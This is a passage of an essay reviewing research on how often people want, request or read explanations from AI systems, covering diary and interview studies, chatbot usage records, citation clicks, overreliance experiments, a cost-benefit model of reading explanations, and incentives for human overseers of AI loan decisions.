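Much of the gap arises because the two methods count different things. An interview usually establishes whether a person wants explanations, and a diary establishes how often. If each of the 20 entries in the hypothetical diary had an independent 7% chance of containing a wish for an explanation, the chance of a person recording at least one would be 1 − 0.93²⁰, or about 77%. Roughly 11 of 14 people could then truthfully tell an interviewer that they sometimes want explanations, even though 93% of the diary entries contained no such wish. The share of people would be lower if a few of them accounted for most of the wishes, as happened with the writing assistant's clicks.

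Memory widens the gap further, because people remember an embarrassing video and forget the hundreds of unremarkable ones around it. When an interviewer asks about recommendations, they describe the ones that bothered them, which are also the ones they wanted explained. A diary includes more of the dull ones. Both the Facebook interviews and the Squid study suggest that people mostly want an explanation when something surprises them.

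Interviews, like surveys, also make it easy to overlook the effort of using an explanation. In real software, people may have to open a menu to find the explanation, then interpret a chart. Showing it automatically saves the click, but people still have to read it. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, were surprised to find that participants in an online study of AI decision support often spent little time on the explanations.

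The effort of using an explanation can't be the whole answer, because Bunt, Lount and Lauzon's interviewees weighed it too and decided against explanations. They expressed the same view in their diaries. These interviews, which were about low-cost systems, differ more from the later interviews about Facebook than from the diaries. The Facebook interviewees were thinking about privacy, and they described an explanation they would like to have. I expect the topic and the questions to matter more than whether someone answers aloud or in writing.

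Some people who say they want explanations may also be expressing a view about how companies ought to treat people. Squid's users wanted to understand the AI systems that affect them, which can be a view of this kind. Someone can hold it without ever opening a chart, just as they can want a contract to be available without reading it. They may value being able to look if the radiator goes cold. A diary that asks only whether they want an explanation now will miss this, and an interview that asks only whether explanations are important will not distinguish it from a wish to read them.

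Researchers can narrow the gap by giving people something concrete to react to. Kim, Watkins and colleagues (2022) interviewed users of Merlin, an app that identifies birds, and showed them mock-ups of four kinds of explanation, including heatmaps that mark parts of a photo and comparisons with example images. People can say that they don't understand a mock-up or wouldn't use it, which is hard to say of an explanation they have imagined themselves. App reviews are written without an interviewer. *A Method and Analysis to Elicit User-reported Problems in Intelligent Everyday Applications* (Eiband, Völkel and colleagues, 2020) analysed 45,448 reviews of Facebook, Netflix, Google Maps and Google Assistant to find the problems that users reported. But people choose when to write a review, and those who were never puzzled have little reason to mention it, so reviews can't be used to estimate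 how often users are puzzled either.

A better test would ask the same people whether they want explanations, have them keep a diary, and log what they open. The Squid study came close, with interviews before and after the attacks, diaries, and a log of page visits. But the diaries covered only suspected attacks, and the log, which would have shown how often people looked at an explanation unprompted, was contaminated.

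## Usage records from chatbots and AI search

Squid's charts took effort to reach and to read, whereas a chatbot user only has to type "why?". If effort is what keeps people from seeking explanations, they should ask chatbots for reasons far more often. Chatbots are an imperfect test, because they usually give some reasons with the answer, which leaves people less to ask about.

### How often people question an assistant

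The AI Fluency Index (Anthropic, 2026) measures how skilfully people use Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant. A Claude model marked which of 11 behaviours appeared in each of 9,830 conversations from one week in January 2026, all with several exchanges. Users questioned Claude's reasoning in 15.8% of conversations and checked facts in 8.7%.

Only some of the 15.8% are explanation requests. Anthropic describes the behaviour in one place as questioning reasoning that doesn't hold up, and in another as asking the model to explain its rationale. Someone who types "that doesn't follow" is objecting, and may want a better answer more than an explanation of the first one. The figure also counts conversations, so the share of individual answers that people questioned is probably much lower.

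Most conversations (85.7%) contained what Anthropic calls iteration and refinement, meaning that the user built on earlier answers instead of accepting the first one. Users questioned the reasoning in 17.9% of these conversations and in 3.2% of the others. This doesn't show that refining an answer makes people more curious about its reasoning, because questioning an answer is itself a way of building on it, and longer conversations offer more chances to ask. Anthropic's *A discussion guide for the AI Fluency Index* raises another possibility, that complex tasks call for both refinement and questioning.

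When Claude produced something like a document, a program or an interactive tool, users questioned its reasoning in 13% of conversations, compared with 16.2% of others (a difference of 3.1 points before rounding). The margin of error is about plus or minus 2 points, so the difference is probably real but could be small. But users refined these outputs more often than others. If refining and questioning were equally linked in all conversations, the questioning rate should have been about 1.4 points higher in these conversations than in others, so it was about 4.5 points lower than expected.

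Anthropic suggests three possible explanations for the drop. People may assume that polished work is finished. The tasks may depend more on appearance or function than on facts, as in user interface design. Or people may check the work elsewhere, by running the code or showing a draft to a colleague. The last explanation matters most for measuring demand, because a person can test a program by running it, without typing anything to Claude. Running a program is often a better test than reading the model's reasons.

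Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, looked at what users typed straight after each answer. They used two collections of real conversations. ShareChat holds conversations that people shared publicly, and the study took those with ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity from April 2023 to October 2025. WildChat holds ChatGPT conversations whose users opted in to the collection. A language model sorted the users' replies, mainly into three kinds:

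- Checking: the user asks for evidence, for the grounds of a claim or for confirmation, without offering a different answer. "What is your source?" and "Are you sure?" both count.
- Challenging: the user disputes the answer, says that it contains an error, or proposes a specific correction or alternative.
- Accepting: the user carries on without visibly doing either.

In 368,644 cases, the answer made a claim or recommendation that someone could check, and the user's reply engaged with it. Users checked or challenged the answer in 28.7% of these cases. A reply that both asked for a source and offered a correction counted as a challenge.

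This rate is per reply, yet it is higher than Anthropic's rate per conversation. At least part of the gap comes from the definitions, since Biswas and Lin also count corrections, alternatives and requests for confirmation. The sample may also contribute. People may share a conversation publicly because they caught the chatbot in a mistake, and the rate was higher in ShareChat (30.3%) than in WildChat (25.2%).

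The denominator also leaves out many answers that nobody questioned. Including replies that didn't engage with a checkable claim lowers the rate from 28.7% to about 22%. The study also excludes answers that received no reply. If each of its 98,007 conversations ended with such an answer, adding them lowers the rate further, to about 18%. Conversations in which someone read a single answer and left don't appear in the study.

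Checking an answer is closer to asking for an explanation than challenging it is. Checks seem to make up roughly two fifths of the combined total for checks and challenges, based on the study's figures for how often one kind of reply follows another. That would be 11% or 12% of the replies in the main analysis, or about 7% of all answers when those that got no reply are included. The figure from Bunt, Lount and Lauzon's diaries was also 7%, but the match is a coincidence because the two studies measure such different things.

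Checks and challenges were concentrated in certain conversations. In the top tenth of conversations with at least five relevant replies, users checked or challenged more than 70% of the time. Such conversations were more common in technical help (14.0%) and information seeking (12.4%) than in writing (5.2%). This makes sense because someone who asks for a friendlier email can judge the result by reading it.

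### Links, doubt and visible reasoning

Biswas and Lin also tested whether users respond differently to answers that contain links, express uncertainty or come with a reasoning trace. They report ratios that compare checking or challenging an answer with accepting it. For example, if users check 15 answers without a link for every 100 they accept, a ratio of 1.73 means they check about 26 answers with a link for every 100 they accept, after adjusting for factors such as topic, answer length and turn.

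| Feature of the answer | Checking, relative to accepting | Challenging, relative to accepting |
|---|---|---|
| Web address | 1.73 | 1.86 |
| Expressed uncertainty | 1.10 | 1.04 |
| Reasoning trace | 1.21 | 1.28 |

The association with links is the largest of the three, but the user's doubt could easily explain both the link and the check. A user who doubts an answer may ask for a source, receive a link, and then check the answer because the doubt remains. The analysis adjusts for topic and platform but not for whether the user had already asked for evidence. Links were also rare, appearing in only 1.33% of the answers analysed, while 31.9% contained language that appealed to research, experts or some other authority. Some links that users saw on screen may be missing from the records, so the true gap could be smaller.

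Whether the AI expressed uncertainty made little difference overall. In technical help, users checked answers slightly more (1.08) and challenged them less (0.86) when it did. A plausible reason is that someone whose printer won't connect takes "this may be a driver problem" as an invitation to ask how to find out.

For reasoning traces, the ratio for checking is too imprecise to show an effect in either direction. Users challenged answers with traces more often in ShareChat (ratio 1.50) but less often in WildChat (0.86). The collections differ in their users, models and recording methods, so neither ratio is strong evidence about traces in general. Within ShareChat's ChatGPT conversations, users checked or challenged 37.6% of answers from reasoning models and 32.5% of answers from other models. People may save their harder or more contentious questions for reasoning models, and that alone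 could produce the difference.

None of these figures shows that anyone read a trace. The researchers recorded a trace when the saved conversation contained one, whether or not the user had looked at it. Neither this study nor the AI Fluency Index measures how often users open reasoning traces, although companies that keep traces behind a click could count the clicks. Even that count would need care. A user may open a trace to pass the time while the model is still working, and close it as soon as the answer arrives. (Whether traces are truthful is a separate question, which matters more to auditors.)

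### When the answer already contains its reasons

An experiment can separate the effect of explanations from the kinds of questions people ask. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people eight difficult yes/no or either/or questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Each question came with an answer from a fictional assistant called Theta. The eight answers covered every combination of right or wrong, with or without an explanation, and with or without three clickable sources. An explanation here meant details supporting the answer, and did not have to describe how a model reached it. After each question, participants could write a follow-up question for Theta or say that they were satisfied.

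| What came with the answer | Follow-up when Theta was right | Follow-up when Theta was wrong | Agreed with the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71.4% | 65.3% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 28.2% | 27.6% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 34.4% | 47.1% | 68.2% |
| Both | 12.7% | 25.6% | 76.9% |

When a correct answer came with an explanation, the share of people who wanted to ask something fell from 71.4% to 28.2%. The 71.4% probably overstates the rate in everyday use, because the form invited a follow-up every time and participants knew they were in a study. The drop is more trustworthy, because the researchers randomised which answers came with an explanation. A low rate of questions in chatbot records can therefore result from the assistant having already given its reasons, just as a lender that sends reasons with every refusal gets no requests for them.

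The explanation reduced follow-up questions just as much when the answer was wrong. About 28% of people wrote a follow-up whether the answer was right or wrong, although those with the wrong answer needed one far more. A fluent explanation seems to have satisfied them, and 82.8% accepted the wrong answer.

Sources worked better in this respect. People who had sources but no explanation asked follow-up questions more often when Theta was wrong (47.1%) than when it was right (34.4%). Some had probably opened a link that contradicted Theta and wanted to settle the matter. In an earlier study by the same researchers, 16 people answered questions with ChatGPT while thinking aloud, and those who noticed a contradiction often asked more questions. One wanted to know whether Tesla's first car came before Dropbox. ChatGPT dated the car to 2008 and then to 2006, and the participant needed three more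 rounds of questions to reach the correct answer.

In the think-aloud study, participants rarely asked ChatGPT for sources at first, and sources appeared in only 17 of 48 tasks. The researchers then showed them example prompts, including one that asked for supporting sources, and had them repeat the tasks. Sources appeared in 30 of 47. Participants could have typed the same request the first time, so typing may not have been the only obstacle, and some may not have thought to ask. But the researchers had also told them to try follow-up prompts, so the increase doesn't show how many would have asked if they had only been told that they could.

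Eltigani, Bin Faisal and colleagues (2025), in *WaLLM*, recorded how 96 people used a WhatsApp chatbot with a "Suggest Follow-ups" button, which offered further questions on the same topic. When the button was available, people used it next only 4.3% of the time. They had to tap it, wait for the suggestions and then choose one, and the researchers suspect that each extra step reduced use. Judging from the design, the suggestions were seldom about the chatbot's reasons, so the 4.3% isn't a rate of explanation requests. It does suggest that an extra tap can discourage people even when they don't have to think of the question themselves.

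### Clicking on a cited source

People rarely open the sources cited in AI search summaries, even though a cited source is a form of justification and opening it takes less effort than typing a question. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* analyses the browsing records of 900 US adults in March 2025. When a Google results page contained an AI-written summary, people clicked on a source cited in the summary in 1% of visits and on an ordinary search result in 8%. When there was no summary, they clicked on an ordinary result in 15% of visits.

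The 1% figure may be slightly off. Pew inferred clicks from the next page each person visited, and it checked that page against at most three sources per summary. It collected the summaries by running the searches again in April, and some may have changed by then. But Pew counted a click on any link that appeared in both the summary and the ordinary results as a click on the summary, which could make the figure too high. The figure is also more than a year and a half old, and both the summaries and people's habits may have changed since.

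Here too, it is hard to know why someone didn't click. People ended their browsing session on 26% of pages with a summary and on 16% of pages without one. Many may have found what they wanted. Someone who wants to know when a museum closes has little reason to read the source, though if the summary is wrong they may arrive after closing time. Some may also have recognised the name of a website they trust and not felt the need to open it.

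In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people opened at least one source for about 26% of the answers that included sources. That is far above Pew's 1%, but these participants were answering test questions and had been asked not to search the web themselves, so the links were their only way to check. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source and 45 opened at least one every time. In the think-aloud study, where a researcher was watching, people checked sources about 64% of the time.

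When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't. The researchers didn't randomise who clicked, and careful people may both click more and answer better, so the whole difference can't be attributed to the links. People who clicked still answered wrongly 63% of the time, even though the sources were real and mostly accurate.

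Sources can affect people who never open them, and a click log would miss this effect. Several participants wrote that having links made Theta more credible, and 29 said that they had rejected an answer because it had none. These people treated links as a sign of quality, but links would be a poor guide to quality in a system that misreads the pages it cites.

### What older adults say they want

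Mathur, Zubatiy and colleagues (2026), in *Sometimes You Need Facts, and Sometimes a Hug*, asked 23 adults aged 65 to 78 which kinds of explanation they would want from an assistant at home. They were 11 couples and one person who took part alone, and one participant in each household had mild cognitive impairment, a decline in memory or thinking. The participants looked at storyboards in which a fictional home robot, for example, reminded someone to stretch or warned of smoke in the kitchen, and then explained why.

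Preferences depended on the situation. For routine reminders, participants liked warm explanations that drew on earlier conversations, such as the robot recalling that they had felt sore the day before. In an emergency, they wanted a short, factual explanation, for example that the smoke detector had gone off. One man said he would be "pretty mad" if the robot were too sweet to him while his kitchen might be on fire.

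Explanations that gave only a confidence score, such as 95% confidence in having detected smoke, received the fewest positive ratings in both situations. Participants wanted to know what the number was based on. Some were more open to scores, and one of them suggested replacing percentages with broad ranges.

Many also wanted explanations in layers, with a short reason first and more if they asked. One participant said of the robot, "you don't want her to assume you want everything every time". Chatbots can already do roughly this, and if the short reason were usually enough, the records of people who use them this way would contain few requests for more.

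These are stated preferences from a small group, and in every storyboard the person had already asked the robot for its reasons. Someone with memory problems may also need the robot to mention a conversation they have forgotten, but not know to ask about it.

### Wrong answers that nobody questioned

Users' failure to question an answer is most worrying when a question would have helped. Eltigani and colleagues graded a sample of their WhatsApp chatbot's answers and judged about 9% unacceptable, usually because they were inaccurate or out of date. They looked for any sign that users had doubted these answers, including a correction, a rephrased question or a request for another answer, and found none for nearly two thirds of them.

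Most of the unquestioned errors came well into people's use of the chatbot, so new users who were only trying it out, and might not have cared whether it was right, don't explain most of them. The two-thirds figure is rough, because the sample of around 360 messages included only about 30 unacceptable answers, and a few heavy users wrote most of the messages. Some users may also have noticed an error and looked the matter up elsewhere, or decided it wasn't worth correcting. Still, 28% of the questions in the sample were about health and well-being, where accepting a wrong answer can be harmful.

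In the chat log, users who accept a wrong answer look the same as users who accept a right one. The researchers could tell them apart only because they had graded the answers themselves.

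## Working out whether an explanation is worth a user's time

Someone who accepts a wrong answer without questioning it has not necessarily been careless. If an assistant is usually right and its mistakes cost little, checking every answer can take more time than the mistakes do. On this view, a user asks for an explanation when

p × G > C

where p is the chance that the explanation leads to a better decision, G is what the user gains from the better decision, and C is the time and effort of getting the explanation and reading it.

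### A film and a loan

Suppose, with invented numbers, that opening and reading the film recommender's explanation takes 60 seconds and has a 2% chance of saving the user from spending 30 minutes on a film they won't like. Two per cent of 30 minutes is 36 seconds, so on average the explanation takes 24 seconds more than it saves. It would be worth reading if it took less than 36 seconds, or if the chance of its helping were above 3.3%.

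Suppose a letter explaining why a loan was refused gives the applicant a 20% chance of gaining $500, after subtracting the work of disputing the decision or applying again. The letter is then worth $100 to her on average, which justifies ten minutes of reading unless her time is worth more than $600 an hour. If her time is worth $30 an hour, the reading costs her $5, and even a 1% chance of the same gain would cover that.

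If the explanation could cause overreliance, the chance of that, times the loss, has to come off the left-hand side.

The user doesn't know p or G before reading, so they decide whether to ask by guessing, but whether asking would have been worthwhile depends on the true values. Even a user who guesses both correctly will leave some needs unmet. The film explanation would have saved half an hour in 2% of cases, but the user can't tell in advance which ones, so it makes sense to skip it every time.

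### Effort in studies of expert systems

The idea that effort limits the use of explanations comes from research on MYCIN's successors. In *Explanations from Intelligent Systems*, Gregor and Benbasat (1999) reviewed experiments on explanations, mostly with knowledge-based systems, which, like MYCIN, draw on stored expert knowledge. According to them, explanations matter to users when something in the output looks wrong, when users want to learn, or when they lack a particular piece of knowledge they need to help solve the problem. They also concluded that people probably won't use an explanation if getting it takes "too much" effort. They advised designers to show explanations automatically where this is unobtrusive, or else to put them behind a link.

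The inequality accounts for learning only if G includes the benefit to later decisions. Someone who spends five minutes learning how a tool works, and then saves ten seconds on each of 200 tasks, saves about 33 minutes in return for those five. A person who considers only the current task will skip the explanation every time, because it would save them just ten seconds on that task.

Dhaliwal and Benbasat (1996), in *The Use and Effects of Knowledge-based System Explanations*, complained that since MYCIN everyone had taken the need for explanations for granted, without a theory of why people use them. They proposed that use depends on the user's expertise, the type of explanation and how far the user agrees with the system. Dhaliwal's 1993 thesis, *An experimental investigation of the use of explanations provided by knowledge-based systems*, had tested these factors on 80 novices and experts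 who used a financial analysis program. Expertise affected which types of explanation people used, but not the proportion of explanations they used. People used explanations of the program's conclusions significantly more than explanations offered beforehand.

The thesis also shows how wrong people's guesses about p can be. Participants who made more use of the explanations that followed a conclusion judged more accurately, but did not find the explanations more useful. Those who made more use of the explanations offered beforehand rated them more useful, but judged no more accurately. Participants chose how many explanations to read, so these associations may not be causal. Still, a team that decides which explanations to keep by asking users which ones helped could easily keep the wrong ones.

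The most direct early evidence about effort is in Mao's 1995 thesis, *An experimental study of the use and effects of hypertext-based explanations*. It compared two versions of a financial-analysis program that contained the same information. One gave users explanations through hypertext links, and the other through conventional linear text. The 55 participants were 26 experienced professionals and 29 accounting students. Novices and experts both requested significantly more "deep" explanations, which supply the underlying subject knowledge, when they had links. Decisions were also more accurate with the links. Since the information was the same, the difference in requests probably came from the effort needed to reach the explanations, although some users may have clicked on links because they were a novelty in 1995.

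Two further studies support Gregor and Benbasat's list of occasions when people use explanations. In *The use of explanations in knowledge-based systems*, Mao and Benbasat (2000) had people think aloud while using a financial-analysis program. The participants requested explanations when something in the program's output seemed anomalous and they had trouble understanding it. *Explanations from knowledge-based systems and cooperative problem solving* reports a field experiment with 41 users of a working program for personal financial planning, who used explanations more when they had to help solve the problem. The inequality predicts this, because a person who only receives a plan has fewer decisions that an explanation could improve.

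### More to read, and a better bargain

In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) found that people don't always see shorter explanations as more worth their time, even if effort puts them off. They played 17 people up to eight recommended songs each and gave them paper sheets explaining the recommender's choices. The sheets differed in completeness (how much of the system they covered) and soundness (how truthfully they described it). For instance, a sound sheet showed samples of the 100 decision trees that the program really used, while an unsound one gave a single feature, such as loudness, as the reason for a song.

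Participants then rated whether the time had been worth it, and how much mental demand, effort and frustration they had felt. Kulesza and colleagues subtracted the ratings of demand, effort and frustration from the rating of whether the time was worth it. People with complete but simplified explanations rated this trade-off more than three times as favourably as people with less complete but more truthful ones. The group whose explanations were both complete and truthful also rated it well, and understood the recommender best. But people with the most simplified, least truthful sheets trusted them least, and one couldn't understand why the sheet mentioned loudness so often.

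So extra information can add more to the benefit users expect than to the effort required. But each group had only four or five people, and none of them had to decide whether to open an explanation. A researcher handed them the sheets and asked after every song why they thought the program had chosen it. In addition, the benefit questions were about whether giving feedback was worthwhile and whether participants would spend as long learning about other recommenders. Squid's four charts were also fairly complete, but its users left them closed. More complete explanations may help people who already read them without leading others to start.

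### Mazes, and the price of a highlighted path

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) describes a more controlled test. Earlier experiments had mostly found that explanations did not reduce overreliance or made it worse. The researchers suspected that people had little reason to check the explanations because doing so took about as much work as doing the task alone.

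Across five studies, 731 participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was normally right 80% of the time. The main explanation was the AI's proposed path, highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall.

| Change | Effect on overreliance |
|---|---|
| Adding the highlighted path, small maze (10×10) | No clear difference |
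| Adding the highlighted path, medium maze (25×25) | No clear difference |
| Adding the highlighted path, large maze (50×50) | Lower |
| Writing the path as directions ("left, left, up") instead of highlighting it | Higher |
| Raising the bonus for a correct answer from 1 to 50 cents | Lower |

Vasconcelos and colleagues had also predicted a drop in the medium maze, so the results don't fit the theory perfectly. The written directions did no better than no explanation, although they described the same path. An additional group of 15 people saw a path that turned blue wherever it continued past a wall, and none of them accepted a wrong exit.

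In these comparisons the explanation appeared automatically, so they show whether people used it, not whether they would have asked for it. The fifth study came closer to measuring that demand. Its 76 participants repeatedly chose between doing a maze with only the AI's suggestion for 100 credits and doing it with the suggestion and an explanation for fewer. The lower offer started at 50 credits and changed with each choice, to find how many credits each person would give up for the explanation. People gave up about 17 more credits for the highlighted path in a medium maze than in a small one, and about 19 more (roughly two cents) for a highlighted path than for written directions.

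The amounts are rough, and the direction of the differences is more trustworthy than their size. The paper's printed formula for adjusting the offer sometimes raises it after someone has chosen the explanation, when it should fall. If the researchers used the formula as printed, a person who chose the explanation every time would appear willing to give up only 67 of the 100 credits.

A highlighted path is also an unusually good explanation, because anyone can see when it crosses a wall. Most explanations don't expose mistakes so plainly. For example, a list of the factors behind a credit score may look reasonable even when the score is wrong.

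Later experiments with text from language models have been less encouraging. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations made people rely more on the AI's predictions, and reliance rose at least as much when the predictions were wrong as when they were right. Persuasive explanations also made decisions slower, so readers incurred C without becoming more accurate on average. Like Vasconcelos and colleagues, *Is That Clear?* (2026) reports in its summary of the wider research that making verification more worthwhile can reduce overreliance. It adds that measures which push people to deliberate can also work, though people rate them less favourably.

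Reasoning traces take much more effort to read than the explanations in the mazes did. *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025) found in user studies that raw traces from DeepSeek's R1 model were more mentally demanding, effortful and frustrating than the alternatives, which included summaries of the same traces. *ReTrace* (Felder and Miller, 2025) turned traces into interactive diagrams, and people understood the model's reasoning more accurately and with less perceived effort than from the raw text.

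At 250 words a minute, a 1,500-word trace takes six minutes to read. If a wrong answer would waste an hour of the user's time, the trace is worth reading only if it has at least a 10% chance of preventing the mistake. A 100-word summary takes 24 seconds to read, so a 0.7% chance is enough. But a summary that leaves out the faulty step may have no chance of preventing the mistake.

### Surprises and disappointments

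Even if explanations take no less effort, the film user who sensibly skips them all can do better if some suggestions look odd. Suppose one suggestion in 20 does, and an explanation has a 20% chance of helping with those and a 1% chance of helping with the others. The average chance is still about 2%, but the explanation of an odd suggestion is worth six minutes, far more than the 60 seconds it takes, while that of an ordinary one is worth 18 seconds. A user who follows the inequality will open 5% of the explanations, which would look like very low demand in a usage record.

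People seem to ask mostly about what surprises them, as the Facebook and Squid studies suggested. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) cites psychological research to the same effect, and *Finding Uncommon Ground* (2025) argues that when people generally trust a system such as a household robot, a question about one of its actions probably means they expected a different one.

In *Does transparency matter when an AI system meets performance expectations?*, Sun, Liao and colleagues (2026) built a fake dating site to create the surprise themselves. They had 227 single people enter their interests and what they wanted in a partner. The site said it normally found five "Top Picks", then showed five, two or ten. Participants got no explanation of the algorithm, a concise one or a detailed one, making nine combinations with about 25 people in each.

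People who were promised five picks but got only two responded best to the detailed explanation. The published accounts differ on the other two groups. According to Penn State's *To explain or not?*, people who got five trusted the site without any explanation, and a simple one was enough for those who got ten. According to the paper's abstract, concise explanations worked better when the site met expectations, and detailed ones helped when it exceeded them. In both accounts, people whose expectations were met needed less explanation than people who were let down.

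The reported outcomes were trust and perceived understanding. Penn State says that participants could request more information, but not how many did. An explanation can also raise trust without improving a decision. Someone who gets two matches instead of five might use the explanation to loosen an overly strict age limit, or might just feel better about a site that doesn't work.

Too much surprise can reduce demand for explanations. In Dhaliwal's experiment, people used the fewest explanations when they agreed with the program very strongly or hardly at all. The inequality accounts for both extremes, since an explanation is unlikely to change the mind of someone who already agrees, and someone who has decided that the program is wrong may see no point in reading one. *EUCA* (2021) studied what end users want from explanations and found a similar pattern. Most participants said they would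 question an AI whose prediction contradicted their own expectation, but some who were confident in their own judgement might lose trust in it and not check its explanation. A log of explanation requests would therefore miss some of the system's most obvious mistakes.

### Explanations people can act on

People who are refused something want to know what would have changed the decision. A counterfactual explanation tells them, for example, that the bank would have approved their loan if they had earned $4,000 more a year. The usual alternative ranks the factors that led to the decision. XAI researchers often favour counterfactuals, and *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms* (Ramon, Vermeire and colleagues, 2021) tested whether consumers prefer them too.

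In two studies, one with 216 respondents and the other with 960, people saw pairs of explanations and chose which one they would prefer. For targeted adverts, the estimates imply that a typical respondent would choose a simple ranking over a counterfactual about 77% of the time, other things being equal. For an approved loan to buy a laptop, a ranking that also listed factors against the applicant would be chosen about 86% of the time. When the loan was refused, no format was significantly more popular than another.

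In this study, a refusal made counterfactuals acceptable but not the favourite. *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (2025), however, found that they were among the most popular explanations of a refused loan, along with contrastive explanations, which compare the outcome with a different one. The pattern makes sense if people value explanations they can use, since someone whose loan was approved has little use for knowing what would have prevented the approval.

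Ramon and colleagues asked respondents to imagine being someone else, such as Vero, a woman who had seen a fashion advert, so no respondent had a real loan at stake. Respondents mostly preferred explanations with six factors to those with three, so they welcomed more information, as people did with Kulesza's sheets. But they had to read both explanations to answer the question, so choosing the longer one added almost no reading.

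Affected people also want explanations they can act on. "You need the explanation to make the appeal," one participant said in *A cold, technical decision-maker* (2020). According to the study, an explanation may seem unnecessary when people wouldn't understand it, when it comes at a bad time, or when they wouldn't expect one from a human in the same situation. An explanation that someone won't understand has a p close to zero, and bad timing raises C. The comparison with humans concerns what people feel entitled to, which the inequality doesn't include.

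### Other reasons why people don't ask

Demand for explanations can be low even when people haven't weighed up whether an explanation is worth their time. They may already understand the system, not know that the explanation exists, be unable to act on it, or have met only bad explanations. They may also trust the system. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) points out that people ask for fewer explanations from someone they trust, even when that person's behaviour is puzzling.

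A team can't use a request rate to distinguish between these, but it can make a change for a random half of its users and compare them with the other half.

| Why people don't ask | What to try | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| It takes too much effort | Shorten the route to the same explanation | Requests rise and stay higher |
| They already understand | Ask them to predict the system's next outputs | Those who never ask predict well |
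| They don't know it exists | Point it out once, without moving it | Requests rise and stay higher |
| They can't act on it | Add a control, such as removing a film from the history | More people read the explanation before using the control |
| They have met only bad ones | Show better ones automatically for two weeks, then only on request | They ask more often than before |
| They trust the system | Tell them how often it is wrong | Requests rise, mainly where errors are likely |

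Some of these tests can mislead. A shorter route to an explanation is usually also easier to notice, so a team testing the effect of effort should first make sure that both halves of the users know the explanation exists. A new control may attract people who only want to use it, so the team has to log separately whether people read the explanation. The prediction test doesn't require splitting users at random, but it does require outputs that aren't obvious, since anyone can predict that a fan of thrillers will be recommended another thriller.

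There is some evidence for each of these reasons. Most of Puglisi's respondents said they understood their recommendations. But all 17 of Kulesza's participants at some point thought the recommender used information it didn't have, such as the singer's tone of voice, even though one of their sheets listed everything it used. People may also not know about explanations, which Penn State's account says social media apps often bury in the fine print of user agreements. Kulesza and colleagues cite Bunt's finding that users with no direct control over a system's reasoning had very low interest in explanations. The trouble people have with raw reasoning traces suggests that many have good reason to expect little from an explanation.

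Several of these reasons fit within the inequality. Already understanding the system makes p small, having no way to act makes G zero, and bad experiences lower a person's guess about p. The cost-benefit account can therefore fit almost any behaviour after the fact, since one can always suppose that a person who didn't ask expected little from the explanation. The account is testable only when a researcher changes the cost or the stakes and predicts the result beforehand, as Mao and Vasconcelos did. Not knowing that the explanation exists is a real alternative to the account, because a person can't weigh something they have never heard of.

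People also want explanations for reasons other than making better decisions. Beretta and Rinzivillo borrow a framework from the psychologist Tali Sharot and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in which people seek information to help them act, to affect how they feel, or to improve their understanding of the world. Each motive can also lead people to avoid information. The dating-site users who got ten picks had nothing to complain about but were still curious. Beretta and Rinzivillo also imagine someone who skips the "limitations" of an AI-written financial plan because reading them would cause anxiety.

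A fuller inequality would add these feelings to the left-hand side, as gains or losses. It would predict that some people avoid an explanation that is free, short and useful. A team could test this by offering the same explanation after good news and after bad news. If people open it less often after bad news, even though it would help them more then, effort can't be the reason.

Users who want only to make a good decision can still misjudge whether an explanation is worth their time. In an experiment in *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants undervalued explanations even when these made their decisions more accurate.

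## Whether people who approve AI decisions look at the reasons

Chan's finding that people undervalue explanations comes from a larger study, most of which put participants in the role of loan officers. When an overseer such as a loan officer makes a mistake, someone else usually bears most of the loss, whereas a person who skips the explanation of a film suggestion risks wasting their own evening. A loan officer who doesn't read the reasons for a low credit score may reject an applicant who would have repaid, but the mistake probably won't affect the officer's pay that month.

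### When the loss falls on someone else

The rule that an explanation is worth reading when p × G exceeds C assumes that the reader gets the whole benefit. For an overseer, G has to be multiplied by s, the share of the benefit that matters to the overseer:

p × s × G > C

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a loan officer needs two minutes, worth $1, to read the reasons for a score, and that reading them has a 2% chance of preventing a mistake that would cost the applicant and the lender a total of $2,000. Reading is then worth $40 to the applicant and the lender together. If the officer feels only 1% of the loss, reading is worth 40 cents to the officer, who will skip it. Reading is worth the officer's time only if the officer feels at least 2.5% of the loss.

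Pay is only one influence on s. A nurse may care a great deal about a patient she has just met, and a clerk who expects to be blamed for a mistake has a reason to look for it. How an employer describes the AI may matter too. *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (Kropp, Bedard et al., 2026) reports on a study of more than 1,200 managers, who found 18% fewer errors when the AI was described as an employee. Individual accountability for errors fell by 9 percentage points, and accountability attributed to the AI rose by 8.

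The 18% probably doesn't hold for managers in general. MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy describes what appears to be the same research. Managers had 20 minutes to review up to five documents containing errors. The researchers told one group that an AI tool had produced the documents, another that a colleague called Alex had, and a third that an AI team member called Alex-3 had. Overall, the differences between the groups were not statistically significant. A large difference appeared only among managers whose organisations already had AI "employees".

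### Wanting the score without the reasons

Chan's main experiment varied what overseers stood to gain. Chan (2025) planned to recruit 2,500 people through the online platform Prolific, according to the study's advance registration, *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment*. Each participant considered two real, unemployed applicants to a private US lender. An AI had classed one as low risk and the other as high risk. The participant could approve $10,000 loans for both or for only one, and the lender carried out that decision if the experimenter drew it at random.

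Half of the participants were to receive a bonus regardless of what happened to the loans, and the other half only if the loans were repaid. The bonuses were $0.50 and $1.00, according to a summary of Chan's paper.

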